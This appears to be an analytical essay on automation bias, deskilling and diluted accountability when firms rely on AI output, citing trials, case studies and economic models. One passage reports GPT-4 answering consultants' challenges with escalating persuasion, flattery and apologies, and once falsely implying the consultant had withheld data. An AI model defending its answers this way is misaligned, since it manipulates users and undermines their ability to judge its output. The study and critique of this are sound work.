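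A randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training in AI protects people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

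Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases. Doctors who received some recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 percent, and their first choice was right in 76.1 percent of cases. These averages cover all six patients, but only three had altered recommendations. If the whole difference came from those three, scores for them were roughly 25 points lower.

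The trial shows that the course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the difference may come from the help that the second group received. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, avoided this problem by measuring how accurate people were without AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below that level, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. Novices may therefore defer most on the questions they are least able to check.

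Fluent writing probably makes wrong advice more persuasive. In the BCG brand experiment, graders gave higher marks to recommendations written with GPT-4 even when the recommendations named the wrong brand. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but reports that none of the clinical studies it identified tested this directly. The Dratsch experiment shows that wrong advice can sway reviewers without fluent writing, since the radiologists saw only a suggested category.

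Warning people that AI makes mistakes is not enough for them to catch a particular error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which warnings lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false statements they read. A manager who knows that AI can produce false statements still has to work out which claims in the pump report to doubt.

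### When a reviewer challenges the model

A reviewer who doubts an answer but does not know the field may ask the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and examined how the model replied when consultants questioned its suggestions.

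GPT-4 first replied with more statistics and arguments for the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data.

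A consultant who understood the case could compare these replies with the company's figures, but one who didn't would have only a longer and more confident version of the answer they already doubted. Walsh's advice to check facts outside the conversation is good, but a reviewer still needs to know which facts to check.

Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. The first objection limits how far the results apply to current models. The second is less convincing, because most consultants without AI chose the same brand in the earlier BCG experiment, which used a similar case. But Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded than of how well its persuasion worked. A newer model that gave in to every challenge would not help much either, since a novice could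 talk it out of correct answers.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who doubt the third premise can reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to make 8,633 takes some time, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 does. If most work were like this, a firm could let novices review reports they could not have written.

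The reply holds when a reviewer can find out whether the work is right without relying on their own judgment. A programmer can run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a mathematical proof, so a reader doesn't have to follow the argument. Anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists. Reviewers who let invented references through often knew enough to catch them but did not look. Ghani suspects that the accounting firms that published such errors reviewed the documents, but not rigorously enough.

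These checks still leave some questions to people who know the field. Someone has to choose inputs that would expose the program's likely faults and make sure that the theorem given to the software is the one the mathematician meant to prove. Someone also has to judge whether a real reference supports the claim it accompanies.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors handle real references. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own. Overall, the system raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

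The sources could also mislead the physicians. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. When the physicians judged that no source supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The questions with convincing sources may also have been harder, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. In the pump report, the 2 percent failure rate could come from a real study of new pumps. Looking up the study would confirm the figure, but only a reader who thought about the pumps' age would see that it does not apply.

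Reviewers can also miss errors that take no specialist knowledge to confirm. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate educational videos and then judge an AI system's ratings of the same videos. The researchers had altered some of the AI ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video, and they told participants to verify the ratings because the system could be wrong. Given one altered rating and one sound one, participants' stated agreement would have identified the altered one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

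Specialists did worse on long research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports that answered the researchers' own questions. Each had published in the field as a first author and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. Some of the claims they checked were unmarked tests with known answers, and their full pay depended on passing these tests. They judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims contained an inserted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the inserted errors.

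The specialists did much better when they had a specific objection to consider. In the next stage, an AI system challenged verdicts it disagreed with and had to supply evidence. The specialists then decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, 90.9 percent of the verdicts on the hidden claims were correct. Some of the improvement came from the better systems, but the specialists still had to recognise which argument was right.

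A reviewer has to find a doubtful claim and then decide whether it is true, and finding it can be harder. A manager who reads a note that old pumps fail three times as often as new ones can look into that claim. Without the note, the manager has to think to ask whether old pumps fail more often, which usually takes some knowledge of pumps.

Omissions are particularly hard to find because there is no doubtful sentence to query. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were all cases where information had been removed from the original papers. The experiment tested models, but people probably face the same difficulty. To notice that the pump report ignores the planned station closures, a reviewer has to already know about the closures or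 think to ask about such plans.

A report can also answer the wrong question correctly. The water utility might do better to replace its oldest 100 pumps now and the rest later, but a reviewer who only checked whether the forecast answered the client's question would approve it. Some judgments may have no test, such as how much extra the utility should spend to avoid a failure that would cut off a hospital.

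The third premise is therefore too strong if "the same competence" means being able to write the whole report. An engineer who has never built a cost model could still see that 2 percent is too low for old pumps. But to catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the knowledge of pumps that would have prevented it, unless a colleague, a test or a checklist points it out.

### The load on people who can check

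Checking also takes time, and if only a few people can do it properly, they end up doing much of it. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) model this problem formally in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. They start from economist Luis Garicano's account of a firm in which workers handle routine problems and pass harder ones to experts. They then add an AI system that can attempt a certain range of tasks but sometimes gives confident wrong answers. They assume that checking and correcting these answers takes time, and that workers can verify them only within their own expertise.

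Suppose a firm's analysts produce 100 reports a month and know enough to check 80 of them. An expert spends three hours checking each of the other 20, or 60 hours in all. If AI lets the analysts produce 300 reports with the same mix of subjects, the expert has 60 to check, which takes 180 hours, more than a normal month's work for one person. Three hours per report may be too low, since Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds.

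The firm could respond by hiring analysts who know more. In Xu and colleagues' model, this is the best policy when AI does workers' tasks by itself. The firm hires fewer junior workers but requires them to know more, so that they can check the output and send less of it to experts. When AI instead extends what workers can do themselves, the firm can hire people who know less. The same is true when the firm gives AI to the experts, because each expert can then support more workers.

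In all of these arrangements, the number of workers per expert first falls as AI improves and later rises. Firms may therefore need as many experts as before, or more, for some time after they adopt AI. The model does not test the third premise, because it assumes that people need expertise to check AI output. It shows what would happen in a firm that understood this need and organised itself accordingly.

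A firm can direct expert review to the work that needs it only if it knows what its workers are able to check. Before AI, an analyst who could not forecast pump failures had no forecast to hand in, so the need for an expert was obvious. Now the same analyst can hand in a finished forecast, and if they believe they understand it, they have no reason to ask for help. The expert's workload may then look manageable because the analyst never sends them the forecasts that most need checking.

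## Skills that fade and skills that never form

A firm with too few people who can judge a pump forecast could try to train more. The argument's fourth premise is that reliance on AI works against this by reducing the supply of competent people. People may lose skills through lack of practice (deskilling), or never acquire them because AI did the work they would have learned from (unformed skills).

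An engineer who last forecast pump failures five years ago may be slow and miss things, but could probably recover the skill with practice. An analyst who has only ever handed in a model's forecasts would have to learn it from scratch. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing experienced people before and after they start using AI, but to detect skills that never formed, they have to compare learners who use AI with similar learners who don't.

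### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas. According to Catrinescu, they compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the system became routine and the three months after.

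Of the 1,443 such procedures, 795 took place before and 648 after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the decline. Once the system was in use, the patients whom doctors still examined without it may have been at lower risk than earlier patients. Statistical adjustment gives this explanation little support, since the odds of finding an adenoma were about 27 percent lower in the raw figures and 31 percent lower after adjustment. But the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and other changes, such as a busier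 schedule, could also lead doctors to miss growths. Riva and colleagues conclude that the study does not establish that AI caused the decline.

Even if AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to the system's prompts and searched less carefully without them. That habit might be easier to correct than a loss of knowledge, though a missed growth is just as bad for the patient either way. The system was also an image detector, not a language model.

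The decline was visible only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI. If they had used it every time, their records would have shown only how well doctors did with its help.

There is some evidence of a similar decline elsewhere. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then gradually dulled their judgment, an effect termed "intuition rust". In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This suggests that many find the idea plausible, though it doesn't measure how much skill they have lost.

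### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which accountants used software to track fixed assets, the buildings and equipment that a business uses for years, and to calculate depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. People find this work complex and tedious. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), the accountants were not concerned about leaving the thinking to the software.

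When the team later prepared reports manually, a client found errors in them. The company realised only then that years of relying on the software had eroded its accountants' expertise. They no longer knew enough to correct the reports, so the company had to pay the software provider to do it. The accountants eventually had to relearn the work.

The company had probably kept treating its accountants as experts in fixed assets because the reports were still correct. A second accountant checking those reports would have been little help if that accountant had relied on the same software for as long. Lovett describes the process as self-reinforcing, presumably because people who know less have more reason to rely on the software.

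The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, so it was more predictable than a language model. That may be why nobody found a reason to check it. The case shows that a firm can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often this happens, since a firm whose clients never spot the errors would not become a case study.

### Programmers learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI can keep a skill from forming, in an experiment with 52 software developers. Each developer did a 35-minute task with an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant running on GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

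Developers who had used AI scored about 50 percent on average, compared with about 67 percent for the others. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the non-users' score, though some summaries call it a 17 percent reduction. According to the figures in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments if AI made no difference. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. The speed result is probably out of date, since current models could do most of such a task themselves, which also makes it more tempting to let them.

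How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, report that those who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand preserved their learning, while those who handed over the coding did not and scored lowest. Caosun and Aral, however, say that the developers who stayed engaged did better than those who delegated but still worse than the group without AI. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better at learning.

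The quiz tested much of what a code reviewer has to do. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. A programmer who learns a library by delegating to a model may be able to produce code that uses it but be worse at finding bugs in that code.

Experiments in schools and universities suggest that the design of a tool can prevent much of the harm. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got 48 percent higher grades in practice, but then did 17 percent worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, 194 physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a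 well-designed class.

It is less clear how long such effects last. In the experiment where AI improved students' unaided test scores for at least a week, those who asked it to explain concepts had larger later gains than those who had it write for them. But Caosun and Aral cite a study in which students who learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who learned without it.

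An analyst with a deadline is in a worse position than any of these students, because the tool is there to produce a pump report and the firm rarely asks whether the analyst has learned anything from it. Unless the analyst uses the tool like a tutor, the result will probably be closer to that of the students with unrestricted access.

### Learning at work

A field experiment with patent lawyers tested whether people learn from AI while doing their jobs. Riva and colleagues report that Autor and colleagues studied 133 lawyers at 11 firms, some of whom received an AI tool for drafting patents. Three months later, the lawyers redlined a draft (marked corrections on it) without AI. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that two raters would score each task independently.

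While they had the AI tool, junior lawyers improved their drafts more than senior lawyers did. But on the redlining task, mostly the seniors benefited from having used AI, and the juniors showed no gain on average.

The seniors got better at correcting drafts, and the juniors did not fall behind colleagues who had worked without AI, so this is not evidence of deskilling. But a partner who saw the juniors' improved drafts might easily have concluded that they were now better at correcting other people's drafts. Three months may be too short to tell whether the juniors were missing anything they would normally have learned.

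Customer-support agents seem to have learned from AI. In a study of 5,172 agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and they kept part of this gain when the system was down. The developers had trained the assistant on text from the company's best agents, so newcomers saw a version of an expert's answer during each chat. They could also quickly see whether the customer's problem went away, whereas an analyst with a pump forecast gets no such feedback.

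*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 system administrators and other IT professionals. Administrators have traditionally learned by doing routine fixes, tracing faults by hand and seeing systems fail. The interviewees now gave much of the routine work to AI. One, who said he was not a programmer, used it to build bots in several programming languages he did not know. Another used it to make, in half a day, data dashboards that specialist analysts usually build.

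These professionals still relied on their own knowledge to check the results. One said AI might complete 60 to 70 percent of a task and that the remaining adjustments required expertise. Another always assumed its answers were wrong on critical tasks. Some had noticed interns who did not seem to understand the foundations of the work, and one warned that people without that understanding could not tell a right answer from a wrong one.

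Changing expectations may leave beginners even less time to learn. One participant said a data workflow that used to take three or four days now took 15 to 30 minutes, and another said some projects had gone from two months to two weeks. Once managers expect that speed, an intern who spends two days tracing a fault by hand looks slow. Managers also see little of the time experienced staff spend checking AI output, so they may not realise that the fast results depend on it.

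The interviews suggest how administrators might fail to develop expertise, but they do not show that this is happening, because the researchers did not test anyone's skill. Experienced workers have probably always found interns lacking in the basics, and nobody compared these interns with those of ten years ago.

### Why workers stop checking a reliable tool

Several formal models explain why a firm might not maintain its workers' skills even when it needs them to catch errors. Their results are predictions based on assumptions about workers and firms, unlike the measurements from the colonoscopy study and the experiments.

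Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor's working paper *Use It or Slowly Lose It* focuses on the worker's decision to check. Two of them explain the model in the Tuck School of Business's *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. A worker receives output from an AI tool and can either check it, which takes effort, or pass it on. If an error gets through, the worker bears only part of the loss and the firm bears the rest. Workers check a tool that is often wrong because they know they have to, and skipping the check does no harm if the tool is perfect. The problem arises with tools in between, which are right often enough to tempt workers to pass on their output unchecked and wrong often enough for this to do harm.

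A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a better tool can then lower profit. Suppose checking a report takes effort that the worker values at £20, and catches any error. An error that gets through costs the worker £100, perhaps in lost reputation, and costs the firm £2,000. The firm cannot see whether the worker checked, but it can pay a bonus for each report that turns out to have no errors.

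Suppose a worker loses £100 whenever an error gets through, and checking a report takes £20 of effort. If the tool is wrong in 25 percent of reports, the expected loss from not checking is £25 per report, so the worker checks. If it is wrong in only 8 percent, the expected loss is £8 and the worker stops checking. To get the worker to check again, the firm must add a £150 bonus for each report without errors, which raises the amount at stake to £250 and the expected loss to £20. A worker who checks lets no errors through, so the firm pays the bonus on every report.

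| Reports with an AI error | Bonus needed for checking | Firm's expected loss without checking | Firm's cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £0 | £500 | Worker checks, at no cost |
| 8% | £150 | £160 | Pay the bonus, £150 |
| 4% | £400 | £80 | Accept the errors, £80 |
| 1% | £1,900 | £20 | Accept the errors, £20 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 25 percent to 8 percent, the firm's cost per report rises from nothing to £150. Its profit falls unless the better tool saves at least that much elsewhere, for example in time spent on corrections. If the tool improves further, the bonus becomes too expensive, and the firm does better to let errors through. Singh and colleagues note that Bastani and Cachon (2025) reach a related result, in which a firm may prefer a less reliable tool because keeping people vigilant with a reliable one costs too much.

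Skill decay makes the problem worse. Suppose the firm accepts a 4 percent error rate, and after a year without checking, the worker can catch only half of the errors. The firm then gives the tool harder reports, which it gets wrong 25 percent of the time. The worker would once have checked these without a bonus. Now checking saves the worker only £12.50 on average and still costs £20 of effort, so the worker passes the reports on unchecked.

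As Taylor points out, firms tend to give AI harder work as it improves, so the tools do not necessarily become more reliable over time. In the model, skill also decays faster on complex tasks, so firms that do complex work often end up either with experts who stay fully engaged or mostly with non-experts who rely on AI. Making skills easier to relearn can even reduce vigilance, because people expect to catch up later.

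The example assumes that someone will notice errors soon enough for the worker to face consequences. With the pump forecast, noticing an error could take years. An analyst who expects to have left by then has almost nothing at stake and may not check the output of even a poor tool.

### Why firms delegate too much

Caosun and Aral's model places the decision with a manager, who chooses what share of a worker's time, *u*, to spend using AI. The worker's skill *S* rises with practice and falls without it:

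d*S*/d*t* = *κ*[*S*max(1 − *u*) − *S*]

Here *S*max is the worker's maximum possible skill, and *κ* is how fast they learn and forget. Skill settles at *S*max(1 − *u*), where the right-hand side is zero. A worker who uses AI half the time therefore ends up with half of their potential skill.

In the simplest case, AI helps experts and novices equally. If *S*max is 1, output is then *S* + *αu* − *γu*², where *S* is the worker's own skill, *u* is the amount of AI use, and *α* is the tool's power. The *γ* term makes each extra hour of AI use less valuable than the last, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. The manager gains output from AI immediately, but the worker loses skill later. The best choice of *u* is (*α* − *κ*/(*κ* + *δ*))/2*γ*, where *δ* measures the manager's impatience.

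Suppose *α* and *γ* are both 1, *κ* is 0.3 a year, and the worker produces 100 units of work without AI. A patient manager, with *δ* at 0.1, has the worker use AI for an eighth of the time. Output rises to 111, then gradually falls to 98 as the worker's skill fades. An impatient manager, with *δ* at 0.5, has the worker use AI for 31 percent of the time. Output rises to 121, falls below 100 after about four years and settles at 90.

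Both managers foresee the decline and accept it for the early gains. Caosun and Aral call it the augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off than without AI. This can happen when the manager plans less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what the skill would be worth to the worker elsewhere. The firm then uses too much AI because it bears only part of the loss from declining skill. In Siderius and colleagues' model, workers check too little because they bear only part of the harm from errors. A firm could have both problems.

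AI can also raise output in the long run. If *α* is 1.5, the patient manager delegates more and output settles at about 105, but the worker's own skill falls by more than a third, to 62.5. The firm sees only the lasting improvement in output, even as it loses much of its ability to tell when the tool is wrong.

Aouad and colleagues get a similar result when workers choose their own effort. More help from AI raises a worker's output at a given skill level. But it also reduces the effort that builds skill, so over time more of the workforce ends up at lower skill levels, and total output can fall.

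In several of these models, the workforce splits by skill. Caosun and Aral find that if AI depends little on the user's expertise, experienced workers can reach their full potential while less experienced ones lose all their skill. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which a highly skilled group exists alongside another that depends entirely on AI. A firm with such a split would still have reviewers today, but few people who could replace them.

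### Firms that share the same experts

A firm could also let its own skills decline and hire an engineer when it needs one. Lovett argues that this works only while other firms keep training engineers. He compares a profession's expertise to a common pasture, which herders can ruin because each gains from adding an animal and all share the damage. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings, but the resulting shortage of experts affects every firm that might need one.

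The risk that a trained worker will leave for a competitor has long given firms a reason to train too few people. According to Lovett, they trained people anyway because they needed juniors to do junior work, and the juniors learned from it. Nobody planned this training as a way to maintain the profession, and AI can end it by doing the junior work instead.

Suppose a consulting firm spends £200,000 on pay and supervision to turn a graduate into an engineer who can judge pump forecasts. The graduate does £120,000 worth of routine work during training, so the net cost is £80,000. The engineer is then worth £300,000, after salary, to whichever firm employs them. If the engineer is as likely to leave as to stay, the firm can expect to receive £150,000 of that value, which is more than the training cost. Once a model does the routine work for almost nothing, the net cost rises to the full £200,000.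 The firm stops training, although the industry would still gain £100,000 from each new engineer.

The shortage would take years to appear. Lovett estimates that today's experts were trained 5 to 20 years ago, so cuts that began in 2023 would affect the supply between about 2030 and 2045. Until then, any firm that needs an expert can find one and has little reason to think anything is wrong. *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026) similarly argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before it existed.

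In Singh and colleagues' model, firms have a reason to keep training workers. When firms in an industry offer similar pay, they can compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. A firm that gives all the interesting work to AI may then lose workers to one that does not. If workers care enough about building skill, their freedom to leave can encourage firms to invest in it instead of discouraging them.

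But beginners could still lose out, even if competition prevents the general decline that Lovett fears. In the same model, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, as insurance against the AI failing. When workers can leave, the firm may shift practice towards people whose skill is already close to the AI's level, because extra skill is worth most to them. One firm may also invest in skill while another hires from the shared pool. If workers care little about what they learn, firms provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave.

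### Fewer jobs for beginners

Lovett separates what researchers have measured from what he predicts. Studies have repeatedly found that people who do well with AI do not necessarily do well without it. No one has shown that any profession is running out of experts, and he says most professions show no measurable disruption to hiring.

The closest evidence on a whole occupation comes from American payroll records. Catrinescu reports that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In the year to May 2026, entry-level postings on Indeed fell 7.5 percent and senior ones rose 14.7 percent.

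Other evidence gives less reason to blame AI. The OECD concluded that language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank attributed weakness in the euro area to a cooling economy. Lovett cites a study of Danish workers that found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. American employers surveyed in spring 2026 typically planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates than the year before.

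None of these figures measures skill. A profession could hire fewer beginners and train them better, or hire just as many and teach them less. Lovett worries more about the second possibility, because employment would look healthy while fewer beginners learned to work without AI.

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, and finds that cuts in junior hiring may not last. As AI improves, juniors can use it to do work that once required seniors, and the junior share of staff rises from 58 percent to 66 percent by 2035. But juniors can become experts only by working on tasks that AI does not cover, and AI leaves fewer of these over time. The firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors. The loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. These dates depend heavily on guesses about how fast AI takes over expert work, so the delay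 before output falls is more believable than the particular years.

The fourth premise is best supported for individual learners who let AI do their thinking, at least in the short term. The evidence is weaker for experienced professionals, some of whom improved with AI. The premise is still a prediction when applied to the supply of experts in a whole profession.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

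How organizations arrange work also affects whether people build and keep skills. Lovett cites Everett and colleagues (2025), who found that workflows requiring doctors to engage actively with AI improved their diagnoses. The finding concerns doctors working with AI, so it does not show that they would keep their skills without it. But having to reason about each case still gives doctors practice they would not get from only approving an answer.

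Some skills may not be worth keeping. If the accounting firm could have relied on its software indefinitely, its accountants would have had little reason to calculate depreciation by hand. Riva and colleagues suggest choosing which skills to preserve by their strategic importance and by how much harm lacking them would do when the system fails. Lovett's argument applies only while AI needs people to check it. If AI became reliable enough to work alone, the loss of reviewers' skills would matter much less, although many reviewers would have lost their jobs.

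People may also be able to review work without ever having produced it. The working paper *Can You Judge without Doing?* points out that film critics judge camerawork without operating a camera, and wine critics rate wines they could not make. It proposes a framework for deciding when a judge needs experience producing the work. If reviewers of AI output are like wine critics, a firm could let AI write all its pump forecasts and still have people who can judge them.

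But wine critics have plenty of practice at judging. They taste thousands of wines, and tasting a wine tells them most of what they need to know about it. Nothing in the pump report shows that old pumps fail more often, so its reviewer has to know this already. Engineers have usually learned it by maintaining pumps, or by making forecasts that turned out wrong. A firm could teach it in other ways, for example by having juniors compare old forecasts with records of what later happened to the pumps, and that might even be quicker than learning on the job. But the firm would have to organise and pay for this training, whereas juniors who wrote the forecasts learned from work that clients were already paying for.

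## Who answers for an error that several people approved

A firm short of expertise could add another review before a report goes out. The argument's fifth premise is that added reviews do not make up for the missing expertise, either because the reviewers all lack the same knowledge or because each relies on the others to check.

### Diffusion and blame

Accountability diffusion happens when responsibility is spread over so many people and tools that nobody feels or bears enough of it to check the work. For example, a pump forecast can pass through three people without being checked because each relies on the others to do it. The analyst passes it on because the manager will look at it. The manager approves it because the analyst has worked on it for weeks, and the partner signs because the other two seem satisfied.

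When the same three people sign, their responsibility can be shared or diffuse. If it is shared, the analyst might answer for the figures, the manager for the method and the partner for the advice, and each knows that nobody else will do their part. It is diffuse if nobody in the firm could say whose job it was to ask whether 2 percent is right for old pumps.

Diffusion of responsibility makes people less careful before an error gets out. Scapegoating happens afterwards, when an organization blames someone to protect others, whatever that person did. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a related injustice, in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, that human protects the system and whoever chose to use it by absorbing the blame.

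Suppose the firm gives the analyst forty AI forecasts a week, allows ten minutes to check each one, and dismisses the analyst when one is wrong. The analyst is then in a moral crumple zone. The failure can also involve diffusion of responsibility, if the manager and the partner approved the forecast without reading it because the analyst had "checked" it.

### Three reviewers

Suppose 1,000 errors reach three reviewers in turn, and each reviewer can catch 60 percent of the errors they see. The table shows how many each would catch under different assumptions.

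| | First catches | Second catches | Third catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful and independent | 600 | 240 | 96 | 64 (6.4%) |
| Second and third relax and catch 20% | 600 | 80 | 64 | 256 (25.6%) |
| All share the same blind spot | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 (40%) |
| All three relax and catch 20% | 200 | 160 | 128 | 512 (51.2%) |

The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, which is correct only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the next reviewer to catch than any others. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so 6.4 percent is close to a best case.

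When the second and third reviewers relax, four times as many errors get through. It would take about four relaxed reviewers to catch as many errors as one careful reviewer. Adding reviewers can make review worse, because if the first reviewer also relaxes, knowing that two more people will read the report, the three together miss more errors than one careful reviewer working alone.

Later reviewers have an understandable reason to check less carefully. If 100 of 1,000 reports contain an error and the first two reviewers are careful, only 16 errors are left for the third, who catches about ten. That is one catch for every hundred reports, so a busy partner doing the third review may well decide the time is better spent on other work.

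A blind spot is a different problem from relaxed reviewing, although the firm's records show three approvals in both cases. The second and third reviewers may be working as hard as they can, but if no reviewer knows that old pumps fail more often, none will question the 2 percent. Making one person answerable for each check can deal with relaxed reviewers, but a blind spot requires the firm to find someone who knows something the others don't.

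### Effort and responsibility in experiments

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when the advice they review is more reliable. He hired 181 professional recruiters to pick the job applicants who were good at mathematics. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, which Dell'Acqua had built from an international survey that tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters got no recommendations, and the others got them from an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

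Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about 30 seconds, and those with the 85 percent AI spent about 19, which was not significantly less than without AI. This is stronger evidence for the claim that an openly flawed tool makes people look harder than for the claim that a good one makes them careless.

The effect on accuracy was small. Recruiters were right about 72 percent of the time without AI, 74 percent with the better AI and 75 percent with the worse one, and the difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer but still borderline advantage on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence. Dell'Acqua's figures do not support a popular retelling, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, in which recruiters with the better AI made worse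 decisions than recruiters with none.

Adding a human reviewer as a safeguard can make results worse. The better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74 percent of the time, because they overruled it on about a quarter of the applications and were usually wrong when they did.

Each recruiter worked alone, so the experiment does not test diffusion among colleagues. But a manager who considers the analyst reliable is in much the same position as a recruiter with the better AI. Some of the audit managers in Tan and Jamal's experiment judged work partly by who had prepared it.

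Khanh Bao Quang Le and Werner Kunz studied responsibility in six experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, reports that people were significantly more likely to accept AI output containing errors when it was unclear who had to check it. They also became more complacent when the work was demanding, when they had several tasks at once, and when they worked in interdependent teams, where they could assume that someone else would catch a mistake. Le and Kunz blame a lack of accountability, not a lack of technical skill. They advise employers to make one named person responsible for monitoring the AI, and to tell employees that someone will ask what they reviewed and why they approved it.

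How much this matters depends on the size of the effect, which Wright does not give. If working in a team cuts the share of errors that the second and third reviewers each catch from 60 percent to 20 percent, a quarter of all errors get through. If it cuts the share only to 55 percent, 8.1 percent get through, and the extra reviews are still well worth having. The experiments support the direction of the fifth premise, but not the claim that added layers are useless.

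### Deloitte and the missing books

In December 2024 the Australian employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed that the team could use a language model to analyse computer code. Shortly before delivering the report, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, tasks it described as publishing work. Every team member had taken training on using AI responsibly, including on checking output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others, and the department then accepted the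 report.

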